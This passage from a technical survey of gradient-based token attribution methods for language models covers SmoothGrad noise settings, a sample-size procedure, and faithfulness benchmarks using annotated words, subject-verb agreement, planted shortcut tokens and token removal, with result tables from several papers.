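| Interpreto | 10 | $\sigma=0.1$ |
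| PnPXAI | 20 | 0.1 |
| InterpretDL | 50 | 0.1, multiplied by the input range for pictures |
| Xplique | 50 | $\sigma=0.2$ |

The effect of a fixed $\sigma$ depends on how many entries a model's embeddings have and how long they are. For an embedding with 768 entries and a length of 1.4, Captum's default adds noise with a length of about 28, which is 20 times the length of the embedding and would leave almost nothing of the word. Interpreto's default adds noise twice as long as the embedding. The example in Interpreto's documentation uses 50 copies and $\sigma=0.01$, which adds noise 0.2 times as long as the embedding. With the same $\sigma$, the noise would be 2.3 times as long for an embedding with 4,096 entries as for one with 768.

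Xplique's documentation recommends a noise level of about 20% of the input range, which is the advice for images. PnPXAI lets an optimiser search noise levels from 0 to 0.95 and sample counts from 10 to 100. The result depends on the optimiser's objective, and an objective based on stability alone would favour either no noise or so much noise that every input gets the same scores.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a range of sample counts or noise levels on a large language model, so users have to find suitable values by experiment. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* averages integrated gradients over only five noisy copies, with five steps each, to keep the computation feasible. The comparison in *GrAInS* favors integrated gradients over SmoothGrad on recent models, but other settings could change the result.

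### A procedure for choosing both settings

The noise level has to be chosen before the number of samples, because it determines the limit that the average attribution approaches, and the number of samples affects only how close the average gets to that limit.

1. Measure the typical length $L$ of the text's embeddings. Choose a ratio $r$ of noise length to embedding length and set $\sigma=rL/\sqrt{d}$. The Pilsen results suggest starting at or below 0.4, for example with 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4.
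2. Compute the target on a few dozen noisy copies at each level. Discard any level at which the average target is far from its value on the clean text. Choose among the remaining levels with a deletion test on other texts, and then keep the level fixed.
3. Draw 20 copies with fresh random numbers. For each copy, take the dot product of each token's gradient with its clean embedding and save the result.
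4. Split the copies into two halves at random, average the scores in each half, and compare the two rankings. Check both the correlation and whether the same tokens come out on top.
5. If the halves disagree, double the number of copies and compare again. Stop when they agree at two successive counts, since a single match can be luck.
6. Report the average over all the copies, along with $n$, $\sigma$ and the agreement between the halves.

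Saving one number per token for each noisy copy is enough for dot-product scores, because the average of the dot products equals the dot product with the average gradient. Scores based on a norm require saving an average gradient vector for each half instead.

The full average is more reliable than either half. If the two halves have a correlation of $r_h$ across tokens, the expected correlation between the full average and another one based on the same number of new copies is

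$$\frac{2r_h}{1+r_h}$$

so halves that correlate at 0.80 imply about 0.89 for the whole. The same reasoning gives a rough forecast. If two halves of 10 copies correlate at 0.5, random error accounts for half of the variation in each. Reducing its share to a tenth takes about 90 copies in total.

The saved numbers can also be used to check whether the gap between two tokens is real. Suppose "hate" averages 2.0 and "movie" averages 1.5, and the difference between them varies from copy to copy with a standard deviation of 2.5. After 50 copies, the gap of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.35, so the order could easily be wrong. After 100 copies, the standard error falls to 0.25, half the size of the gap.

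A hundred copies take 100 forward and 100 backward passes, about as much computation as 200 forward passes. Comparing the two halves of the copies requires no more passes. Leave-one-out scores for a 24-token review take only 25 forward passes, so SmoothGrad saves computation only on much longer texts. If two tokens still swap places in the ranking at the largest number of copies the user can run, it is most accurate to report them as tied.

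## Testing scores against words known to matter

Scores can stop changing as a user adds noisy copies and still be highest for the wrong words. Researchers can check this by measuring how often a method ranks words near the top when those words are already known to matter. They identify such words by asking people, by applying rules of grammar, or by planting a cue in a model's training data.

People can mark the words that justify a label, such as the adjectives that make a review positive. These are the words that would convince a reader, so agreement between them and the attribution scores measures plausibility. That agreement is evidence of faithfulness only if the model uses the same words.

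Grammar gives stronger evidence of which word matters in cases like "The keys to the cabinet are", where the plural subject "keys" requires "are". A model that nearly always picks the right verb despite the singular "cabinet" most likely gets the number from the subject, but other words can carry the same information.

A researcher plants a cue by adding training examples in which an invented token determines the label, then checks that the trained model's predictions depend on that token. This gives the best evidence of faithfulness because it is based on the model's behaviour rather than a person's reading of the text.

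### Scoring one ranking

Suppose that annotators mark "acting" and "superb" as the reasons why "The acting is superb but the plot drags" counts as positive. A method gives these invented scores for the logit of "positive":

| Word | The | acting | is | superb | but | the | plot | drags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.8 |

The ranking starts with "superb", "but" and "acting", so the marked words are at ranks 1 and 3. A common measure is average precision. At the rank of each marked word, it takes the share of words so far that are marked, and then averages these shares:

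$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{1}+\frac{2}{3}\right)\approx 0.83$$

Other measures give different results for the same scores, and so does ignoring the signs, which moves "drags" ahead of "acting":

| Measure | Signed scores | Absolute values |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Precision in the top two | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Words to read before both are found | 3 | 4 |
| Reciprocal of the best rank | 1.00 | 1.00 |
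| Share of the total positive score | 0.68 | 0.48 |

An average precision of 0.83 is less impressive given that random orderings of these eight words average 0.43. The random average is higher when annotators mark a larger share of the text. All the measures also count the high score for "but" as an error. If the model does use "but" to discount the complaint that follows, the score is correct and the annotators missed a word that matters.

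### Words that people marked

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, used annotated sentence pairs, film reviews and tweets. For the sentence pairs, the model had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or did neither. These are the average precisions for BERT, averaged over the texts and over five trained models:

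| Method | Sentence pairs | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.297 | 0.079 | 0.573 |
| Plain gradient, mean | 0.614 | 0.187 | 0.725 |
| Guided backpropagation, mean | 0.340 | 0.109 | 0.589 |
| Guided backpropagation, L2 norm | 0.615 | 0.189 | 0.726 |
| Gradient times input, mean of the products | 0.356 | 0.118 | 0.620 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm of the products | 0.624 | 0.193 | 0.774 |
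| LIME | 0.465 | 0.127 | 0.745 |

Guided backpropagation discards negative gradients at ReLU functions. BERT normally uses a different activation function, so the method should give the same scores as the plain gradient. The two mean scores differ greatly, probably because the software took absolute values before averaging the plain gradient, as Captum does by default, but kept the signs for guided backpropagation.

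Keeping the signs is disastrous in BERT because of its first layer normalization. That step subtracts the mean of each token's summed embedding $\mathbf{z}$, so adding the same number $c$ to every entry changes nothing:

$$f(\mathbf{z}+c\mathbf{1})=f(\mathbf{z})\quad\Rightarrow\quad\sum_k\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k}=0$$

The signed mean of the gradient is therefore zero for every token, and any nonzero value the computer returns is rounding error. The signed means in the Pilsen experiments have the same defect, with or without smoothing. The identity doesn't apply to Llama because its normalization does not subtract the mean.

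Even good agreement with people may have little to do with what a model has learned. With an LSTM, an older recurrent network, the plain gradient's average precision on the film reviews was 0.106 before training and 0.108 after. On the sentence pairs, the untrained LSTM reached 0.41, well above the 0.297 for random scores. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't show that scores explain a prediction, and they found that models with high agreement didn't necessarily do well in deletion tests.

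Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020), in *QUACKIE*, objected that annotation rewards methods for matching human intuition. To avoid using annotators, they had models predict whether a passage contained the answer to a question, and treated the sentence with the answer as the one that should score highest. Removing that sentence lowered the average probability of "answerable" by 0.70 for one model and 0.62 for the other. Removing everything else lowered it by only 0.04 and 0.03, so the chosen sentence clearly affected the models' predictions.

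When Rychener and colleagues added up token scores within each sentence, the plain gradient identified the right sentence in 91.1% of passages for a model based on ALBERT and 74.7% for one based on RoBERTa. The figures were 91.3% and 61.0% for SmoothGrad with five noisy copies, and 85.9% and 66.7% for integrated gradients. Random choices were right about a quarter of the time. Both models normalize their embeddings as BERT does, which would have made a signed sum useless, so the high figures imply that the software took absolute values. If it did so before averaging the noisy copies, that would defeat the purpose of smoothing and explain why SmoothGrad brought no real gain.

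### Nouns that agree with the next word

*Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models* (Ding and Koehn, 2021) gives much better evidence for SmoothGrad. It tests models that predict the next word, using texts that stop just before a verb or pronoun. After "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", the next word should be a plural verb such as "are", to agree with "companies", but the singular nouns "U.S." and "Europe" might mislead the model.

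A model's choice of the next word depends on more than grammar. After "At the polling station people", the words "polling station" make "vote" more likely than "sing", but they don't determine whether the verb is plural. Ding and Koehn therefore replaced the final layer, which scores the whole vocabulary, with one that predicts only singular or plural, or only masculine or feminine. They trained only the new layer. This removes much of the irrelevant influence, but the attribution scores now explain the new layer's output, which may depend on information that the original model would not have used to choose its word.

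If the model predicts the correct category, a method passes when the highest-scoring noun that matches that category outranks the highest-scoring noun that doesn't. If the model predicts the wrong category, the misleading noun should rank first. Unlike a fixed list of correct words, this test accounts for what the model predicted.

They used two kinds of sentence for each type of agreement:

- **Verbs:** 1,448 cases from the Penn Treebank, a collection of annotated real text, and 6,280 sentences built from templates, called Syneval.
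- **Pronouns:** 586 passages from the CoNLL-2012 collection, often several hundred words long, and 1,000 template sentences from Winobias, such as "The bride examined the son for injuries because".

The models were an LSTM with 162 million parameters, a QRNN (a faster relative of the LSTM) with 154 million, and a 16-layer transformer with 247 million. SmoothGrad used 30 noisy copies, with the variance of the noise set to 0.15 times the norm of the embedding matrix. Integrated gradients used 100 steps. Every method multiplied gradients by the input. These are the pass rates:

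| Model | Method | Penn Treebank | Syneval | CoNLL | Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Gradient times input | 0.551 | 0.723 | 0.674 | 0.781 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.842 | 0.895 | 0.956 | 0.994 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.734 | 0.849 | 0.829 | 0.806 |
| LSTM | Gradient times input | 0.452 | 0.304 | 0.288 | 0.403 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.780 | 0.950 | 0.799 | 0.984 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.816 | 0.888 | 0.585 | 0.881 |
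| QRNN | Gradient times input | 0.463 | 0.511 | 0.669 | 0.242 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.575 | 0.707 | 0.503 | 0.790 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.697 | 0.797 | 0.737 | 0.768 |

SmoothGrad performed best on all four datasets for the transformer. Gradient times input was barely better than chance on the Penn Treebank, where random scores would pass about 54% of the time. A preference for recent words can't explain the high pass rates, because when the model was right, a rule that always chose the nearest noun would have passed only 14% of the Syneval cases and none of the CoNLL cases.

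The ranking of the methods changed with the model's architecture and depth. Integrated gradients beat SmoothGrad on one dataset for the LSTM and on three for the QRNN. For the QRNN on CoNLL passages, SmoothGrad did worse than unsmoothed gradient times input. Among smaller transformers that Ding and Koehn trained for comparison, integrated gradients worked better on the Penn Treebank in deeper models and SmoothGrad in shallower ones.

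Smoothing helped only when the gradient was also multiplied by the input, as in the Pilsen experiments. When Ding and Koehn took the norm of the gradient instead, the transformer's pass rate on the Penn Treebank was 0.604 without smoothing and 0.592 with it. Norms are at a disadvantage on this test because they have no sign, so they can't show that "Europe" counts against "are". Undoing the cancellation from layer normalization can't be the only way smoothing helps the dot product, because the LSTM gained even more than the transformer, and LSTMs ordinarily have no layer normalization.

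The test is also lenient because it only requires one noun to score higher than another. A method could pass even if it gave "wanting" or "to" the highest score in the sentence.

### Substituted words and a distilled model

To include the other words, Ding and Koehn ran two tests that compare the scores of all the words. In each test, they made a change that should not affect the model's reasoning and measured the correlation between the scores before and after.

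The first test substitutes nouns of the same gender or number. "The nun bought the son a gift because" becomes "The woman bought the boy a gift because", and each word should keep roughly the score that its position had before. The second test distils the model, which means training a smaller one to imitate its outputs. The transformer went from 16 layers to 4, the LSTM from 3 to 2, and the QRNN from 4 to 3. These are the average correlations for cases where the model predicted the expected category:

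| Model | Method | Substitution: Syneval | Substitution: Winobias | Distillation: Penn Treebank | Distillation: Syneval | Distillation: CoNLL | Distillation: Winobias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Gradient times input | 0.367 | 0.545 | 0.160 | 0.219 | 0.289 | 0.104 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.604 | 0.775 | 0.584 | 0.598 | 0.688 | 0.656 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.521 | 0.542 | 0.239 | 0.450 | 0.219 | 0.310 |
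| LSTM | Gradient times input | 0.532 | 0.447 | 0.325 | 0.370 | 0.301 | 0.082 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.481 | 0.560 | 0.242 | 0.453 | 0.190 | 0.071 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.736 | 0.735 | 0.548 | 0.439 | 0.256 | 0.435 |
| QRNN | Gradient times input | 0.226 | 0.566 | 0.208 | 0.228 | 0.147 | 0.212 |
| | SmoothGrad | 0.166 | 0.184 | 0.043 | 0.144 | 0.010 | 0.063 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.448 | 0.499 | 0.259 | 0.316 | 0.305 | 0.303 |

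SmoothGrad was again the most consistent method for the transformer, but it was the least consistent for the QRNN. With the LSTM on Winobias sentences, SmoothGrad picked the right noun 98% of the time, but its scores before and after distillation were almost uncorrelated.

Ding and Koehn present both tests as measures of faithfulness, but the distillation results are hard to interpret. The smaller model learns to give the same answers but may reach them from different words, in which case faithful scores should differ. The substitution test can instead reward unfaithful scores, since a method that always gave the second word the top score would pass it perfectly. Ding and Koehn advise trusting scores only when they do well on both kinds of test, and running the tests on the exact model of interest.

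### Finding the subject in newer models

Ding and Koehn accept any noun with the right number, whereas Arras and colleagues require the verb's actual subject. Their benchmark contains about 29,000 sentences from Wikipedia, each with one to four nouns of the opposite number between the subject and the verb. A parser identified the subjects. The target is the logit of the predicted verb form minus the logit of the other form. The test includes only sentences where the model predicted the correct form, which the models did 92% to 97% of the time.

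The comparison includes two forms of LRP and a method called ALTI-Logit. ALTI-Logit splits the logit into contributions from each block and traces those of the attention blocks back to the tokens, but it doesn't trace the contributions of feed-forward blocks any further. The table shows how often at least one of the two highest-scoring tokens belonged to the subject:

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
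|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.080 | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |
| Plain gradient | 0.775 | 0.555 | 0.592 | 0.579 | 0.283 | 0.275 |
| Gradient times input | 0.292 | 0.212 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| LRP, constant attention weights | 0.688 | 0.560 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.641 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| ALTI-Logit | not tested | not tested | 0.867 | 0.885 | 0.690 | 0.614 |

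The plain gradient tied for first place on BERT base but was hardly better than chance on Llama. The chance level is higher for GPT-2 and Llama because they receive only the text before the verb, typically eight or nine tokens, while BERT receives the whole sentence with the verb masked. GPT-2 and Llama have similar components, but ALTI-Logit was best on GPT-2 and AttnLRP was best on Llama, and Arras and colleagues could not explain why.

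The share of positive score that fell on the subject gave similar results. For the smaller Llama model, it was 0.387 with AttnLRP, 0.183 with gradient times input, 0.151 with the plain gradient and 0.127 with random scores. Another measure was misleading because it counted even a tiny positive score on an irrelevant word as a full error. It treated a subject token as correct if its score was positive, and any other token as correct if its score was zero or negative. Random scores got 50% on this measure, AttnLRP got less than 41% on every model, and the plain gradient got 4% on BERT because its scores are norms, which are never negative.

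Mistakes in the known answers can distort results as much as a bad measure. Ferrando and colleagues built a similar benchmark in 2023, but it took the first subject in the sentence as the answer, and that subject may belong to a different verb. ALTI-Logit's mean reciprocal rank on GPT-2 small was about 0.60 with those answers and 0.81 with the corrected ones.

Arras and colleagues left out SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. They argue that both methods need more computation, and that someone explaining a real prediction has no known answer to use for tuning the noise or choosing the baseline. We therefore can't tell from their results whether smoothing would have made gradient times input work on Llama, as it did on Ding and Koehn's much smaller transformer.

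### When a model relies on other words

The main objection to tests based on annotation or grammar is that the model may not use the words people expect. When it doesn't, a method that correctly identifies the words it used will score worse than one that highlights sensible words regardless of the model.

Ding and Koehn found a possible case of a model predicting correctly from the wrong word. Their distilled transformer correctly predicted a singular verb after "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery". The subject is "fact", but all three attribution methods gave the top score to "recovery". The methods may all have been wrong, or the model may have taken the number from the nearer noun and been right by luck. The methods pass this test either way, because "recovery" is also singular. They would fail a test that accepted only the subject, even if their scores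 described the model accurately.

Classifiers also learn patterns that no annotator would think to mark. Earlier researchers found that when a review contains a rating such as "7 / 10", the prose has little effect on the predictions of BERT models trained on IMDB reviews. Developers want to find such patterns when debugging, so a test that lowers a method's score for revealing them is a poor guide for that purpose.

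### Planting a cue in the training data

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, met the objection by deciding for themselves what the model would rely on. They invented tokens that were absent from the data and used them to create three kinds of shortcut:

- A single token determines the label.
- A token determines the label only if a second, special token is also present.
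- Two tokens determine the label by their order.

They copied some of the original texts, inserted the tokens at random positions, and set the labels as the shortcut required. These copies made each training set 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted only one of the tokens into some ordinary examples without changing the label, so that neither token was informative by itself.

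They then checked that the models had learned the rule. On new texts containing the shortcut, these models were right at least 99.7% of the time, while models trained only on the original data were right 50% of the time. The original words therefore did not help predict these labels. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by less than one percentage point.

Bastings and colleagues applied this test to short film reviews (SST2), long ones (IMDB) and toxic comments. These are the shares of shortcut tokens found at the top of the ranking for the reviews. "Top" means the first token for a one-token shortcut and the first two for the others.

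| Model | Method | Short: single | Short: in context | Short: ordered | Long: single | Long: in context | Long: ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Gradient, L2 norm | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| | Gradient, signed mean | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| | Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| | Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
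| | LIME, 3,000 samples | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| LSTM | Gradient, L2 norm | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| | Gradient, signed mean | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| | Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| | Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| | LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

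On BERT, changing only the reduction rule took the gradient's results from nearly perfect to worse than a coin toss. The L1 norm did as well as the L2 norm. The signed mean failed, as the algebra predicts, because it leaves only rounding error, which tends to be larger where the gradient is larger. The shortcut token then gets an extreme score with a random sign and lands near the top or the bottom of the ranking. In the long reviews, the single shortcut token ranked 132nd on average.

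Another sign of rounding error is that switching the target from a logit to a probability slightly changed the signed-mean results for BERT, though not for the LSTM. This switch should not alter a ranking based on a single gradient.

With zero vectors as the baseline, integrated gradients on BERT matched gradient times input in all nine tests. Layer normalization would explain this if Bastings and colleagues took gradients at the summed embeddings, because the gradient would then point the same way along nearly the whole path and averaging would only rescale the scores. The mask token was a better baseline, but integrated gradients still never beat scoring by the norm. Using 1,000 steps instead of 100 rarely helped.

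The norm worked well on BERT but not on the LSTM, where it typically found one token of a pair and missed the other. Gradient times input worked well on the LSTM and badly on BERT. Even on the LSTM, its score on long reviews fell from a perfect 1.00 for a single-token shortcut to 0.35 when the shortcut needed a second token for context.

### What a planted cue leaves open

Planting a cue removes the doubt about whether the model uses that cue, but not about which other words it uses. An invented token that determines the label by itself is also far more conspicuous than ordinary evidence, where twenty words may each contribute a little. A method that finds the planted token can still score the words in ordinary text inaccurately.

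The norm may have ranked the planted tokens highly partly because they were new. If their embeddings were shorter than those of ordinary words, layer normalization would have enlarged their gradients whether or not the tokens mattered. One check would be to score ordinary reviews that contain only one token of a two-token shortcut, where that token has no bearing on the label, and see whether the norm still ranks it first. Another would be to plant an existing word, which Bastings and colleagues say their procedure allows if the data contain no counterexamples.

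Planting an artificial shortcut also changes the model. A developer who trains a copy with the shortcut learns how well the method explains the copy, and has to assume that the original behaves similarly.

With large language models, a researcher can put the cue in the prompt instead. In *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024) gave models lists of examples, all but one of which fit two rules. For instance, turning "aa" into "aaaa" could mean adding two letters or doubling the number of letters. The remaining example, such as "vvv" becoming "vvvvv", showed which rule was right, and a good method should give that example one of the two highest scores. They tested six models from the Llama 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models to make sure they could solve the tasks,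 but the overall conclusions were the same without fine-tuning.

Removing examples one at a time generally worked best, as expected, since the task becomes ambiguous without the decisive example. Among the gradient methods, the L1 norm often beat integrated gradients, but the two were not compared on equal terms. Ye and colleagues used the norm to explain the difference between the right and wrong answers' probabilities, and integrated gradients to explain only the right answer's probability. They also used a zero baseline for integrated gradients.

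No method was reliable across tasks and models, and the gradient methods generally did worse on larger models. Some methods often failed even when the prompt was a list of letters paired with numbers and the model only had to repeat the number for a given letter.

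## Testing scores by removing or masking tokens

Removal tests delete the highest-scoring tokens, run the model again, and measure how much the prediction changes. Unlike tests with marked or planted words, they work on any text, because the researcher doesn't need to know beforehand which words matter. They measure the model's own behaviour, so they bear directly on faithfulness. But removing words can also change a prediction for reasons unrelated to those words, and researchers have proposed several ways to separate the two effects.

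### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues defined the two standard measures in 2020 as part of ERASER, a benchmark built on texts with human-marked evidence. Let $f(x)$ be the model's probability for its original answer and $T_k$ the $k$ highest-scoring tokens. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when those tokens are missing. Sufficiency is the fall when only those tokens remain:

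$$\text{comp}_k=f(x)-f(x\setminus T_k)\qquad\qquad \text{suff}_k=f(x)-f(T_k)$$

A good method has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The second name is confusing, since a low number means that the tokens do suffice.

Take "The acting is superb but the plot drags" again, with a method that ranks "superb" first, followed by "but", "acting" and "The". Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for the full sentence. The other probabilities are also invented:

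| $k$ | Text without the top words | Probability | Comprehensiveness | Top words alone | Probability | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The acting is but the plot drags | 0.30 | 0.60 | superb | 0.97 | −0.07 |
| 2 | The acting is the plot drags | 0.15 | 0.75 | superb but | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 4 | is the plot drags | 0.05 | 0.85 | The acting superb but | 0.92 | −0.02 |

Sufficiency can be negative here because the missing words include "drags", which counted against the answer. Researchers usually average each score over several values of $k$, which gives 0.73 for comprehensiveness and −0.02 for sufficiency in this example. The average fall is called the "area over the perturbation curve".

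Suppose another method swaps "superb" and "acting" in the ranking. Removing "acting" lowers the probability by only 0.04, and removing "acting" and "but" lowers it by 0.30. Both methods choose the same first four words, so removing those gives the same drop of 0.85. The second method's average drop is 0.40. The average is higher when a method ranks the decisive word first, but it doesn't depend on the size of the scores.

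The two measures can also disagree. If a model predicts golf for anyone who is a lawyer or lives in Palm Coast, either fact alone is sufficient, and the probability falls only when both are removed. A method that ranks one fact first and the other last scores well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness.

### What a model makes of damaged text

Deleting "superb" from "The acting is superb but the plot drags" leaves an ungrammatical sentence, "The acting is but the plot drags". If the probability of the model's original prediction then falls, the model may have relied on "superb", or its output may change erratically when sentences are broken. Masking is less of a problem for BERT, which was trained on masked text, than for models trained only to continue ordinary text.

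*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* measures the damage with two versions of Gemma-2b, one fine-tuned to classify short film reviews and the other trained to follow instructions. The threshold for abnormal text was the 99th percentile of how improbable each model found 200 original sentences. These are the shares of altered sentences beyond that threshold, averaged over changes to the top 10% to 50% of tokens as ranked by the L1 norm of the gradient:

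| Change to the top tokens | Fine-tuned model | Instruction-following model |
|---|---|---|
| Erased | 0.3% | 19.9% |
| Replaced with an unknown-word token | 0.6% | 97.5% |
| Replaced with a mask token | 0.0% | 94.8% |
| Hidden from attention | 0.1% | 80.9% |
| Rewritten by Pythia-1.4B | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| Rewritten by Pythia-2.8B | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Rewritten by GPT-J-6B | 0.7% | 8.3% |

For the instruction-following model, nearly every masked sentence was abnormal. The fine-tuned model's low figures are weaker evidence of resilience than the paper takes them to be, because training on labels can reduce a model's knowledge of ordinary language. The model would then assign low probability even to the original sentences, making the threshold too loose to flag masked sentences as abnormal.

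One remedy is to train the model on damaged text, so that the test inputs resemble its training data. Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019 to remove the top-scoring inputs from the training data as well as the test data and retrain the model. If accuracy falls, the removed inputs must have carried information that the rest did not. But the retrained model may use different words from the original. Where reviews contain several words of praise, it can learn to use the ones that are left, and its accuracy may hardly change even if the original model relied on the missing word. Vafa and colleagues suggested in 2021 fine-tuning a model on partly erased texts and then explaining the fine-tuned model. The explained model and the tested model are then the same, but that model differs from the one the developer started with.

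### Filling the gaps with fluent text

The rewriting in the table is another remedy. *Counterfactuals* trains a second language model, called the editor, to restore texts in which 5% to 50% of the tokens are masked, given the text's label. The test then masks the 10% of tokens that an attribution method ranks highest and gives the editor the original model's second-choice label, so that the editor fills the gaps with words that suit that label. If the prediction doesn't flip, the test masks another 10%, up to 50%. A better attribution method should need fewer masked tokens to flip the prediction.

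These are the average percentages for short reviews (SST-2) and long ones (IMDB), averaged here over the three editors. Each figure comes from 200 texts per editor, and lower is better:

| Method | Fine-tuned: SST-2 | Fine-tuned: IMDB | Instruction-following: SST-2 | Instruction-following: IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, L1 norm | 33.5 | 30.6 | 41.2 | 42.8 |
| Gradient times input | 41.0 | 36.3 | 43.2 | 41.6 |
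| Integrated gradients | 45.1 | 43.4 | 44.7 | 43.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 35.2 | 33.3 | 41.1 | 43.2 |
| KernelSHAP | 45.0 | 43.8 | 43.7 | 43.5 |
| Random scores | 45.0 | 43.2 | 44.6 | 45.8 |

A text that never flips counts as 50%, so an average of 45% means many predictions never flipped. The plain gradient was clearly useful on the fine-tuned model, but on the instruction-following model it was only about three percentage points better than random scores. No method consistently beat random scores on news articles with the instruction-following model.

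The result for integrated gradients is weak evidence of how well the method can perform, because it used only five steps and a baseline of zeros. The scores were also meant to explain why the model preferred its answer to the alternative, but each answer's scores were rescaled to length 1 before being subtracted, which can change a token's sign. For example, if two tokens score (4, 3) for the answer and (0, 1) for the alternative, the difference is (4, 2), so both tokens favour the answer. After rescaling, the difference is (0.8, −0.4), and the second token appears to oppose it. The KernelSHAP scores were rescaled in the same way.

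For the instruction-following model, the attribution methods ranked similarly whichever of the three editors replaced the tokens, while the rankings from erasing and masking tokens correlated poorly with each other. This is a reason to prefer fluent replacements, although the editors were trained on the same task and may share biases.

A fluent edit can flip a prediction even if the replaced word had no influence on it, as when an editor replaces "really" with "not" in "The film is really good". A method can therefore score well on this test by finding places where a new word can change the answer, which are often but not always the places where the old word mattered. The paper also acknowledges that an editor may flip labels by exploiting a shortcut in the model.

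Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a replacement by averaging over all of them. For a prompt $p$ and response $r$, the score of the token at position $i$ is

$$A_i=\log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{\sum_v q_i(v)\,P(r\mid p\text{ with }v\text{ at position }i)}$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary and $q_i(v)$ is how likely $v$ is at that position given the rest of the prompt. Bayes' rule lets them compute $q_i$ from the model's ordinary next-token probabilities. Suppose only "hot" and "cold" fit a gap, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the response has a probability of 0.5 after "hot" and 0.1 after "cold". If the prompt says "hot", the denominator is $0.6\times0.5+0.4\times0.1=0.34$ and the score is $\log(0.5/0.34)\approx0.39$.

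The replacements are as natural as the model's probabilities allow, but a predictable word scores close to zero. If the rest of the prompt makes "hot" 99% likely, its score falls to 0.008, even though replacing it with "cold" would cut the response's probability to a fifth. The method also takes a lot of compute because it sums over the vocabulary.

Shilpika and colleagues compared their method with gradient times input and Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients at random points between the input and a set of baselines. The tests covered six models with up to 1.7 billion parameters and included comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a deletion curve. Their method usually did better than the alternatives or came close. The comparison used only seven prompts, including one with a false premise, about the year Albert Einstein visited Mars. The comparison also favours their method, because the deletion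 curve replaces tokens and can use the change in the response's log-probability, which is close to what the method computes.

### Masking in proportion to the scores

Ordinary comprehensiveness and sufficiency treat every token above the cutoff alike. In 2023 Zhao and Aletras proposed soft versions that use the scores themselves, and Zhao and Shan used them for text generation in 2024. As Huang and Chan define them, the scores $s_i$ must lie between 0 and 1, and each becomes the probability of keeping that token:

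$$\mathbf{x}'_i=e_i\,\mathbf{x}_i,\qquad e_i\sim\text{Bernoulli}(s_i)$$

Here $e_i$ is 1 with probability $s_i$ and 0 otherwise, so a token with a score of 0.9 keeps its embedding in nine draws out of ten and has it set to zero in the tenth. A second set of masks keeps each token with probability $1-s_i$, which tends to remove the high-scoring tokens. Let $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ be the distances that these masks move the model's distribution over the next token, and $\Delta_0$ the distance when every embedding is zero. The soft measures are

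$$\text{Soft-NS}=\frac{\max(0,\,\Delta_0-\Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}\qquad\qquad \text{Soft-NC}=\frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0}$$

for sufficiency and comprehensiveness respectively, and higher is better for both. If zeroing everything moves the distribution by 0.8 and the two kinds of mask move it by 0.2 and 0.6, both measures equal 0.75.

The aim was to avoid unnatural inputs, but this version only partly does so because each draw still sets some whole embeddings to zero, which never happens in real text. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues describe masking parts of each vector instead, which spreads the masking out but creates vectors that match no word.

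Huang and Chan found a different flaw. A method with larger scores keeps more words, so its Soft-NS can rise whether or not it has found the right ones. On film reviews with a Llama model, they counted the words that each method's raw scores would keep on average:

| Method | Words kept | Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Plain gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
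| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 0.086 |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |

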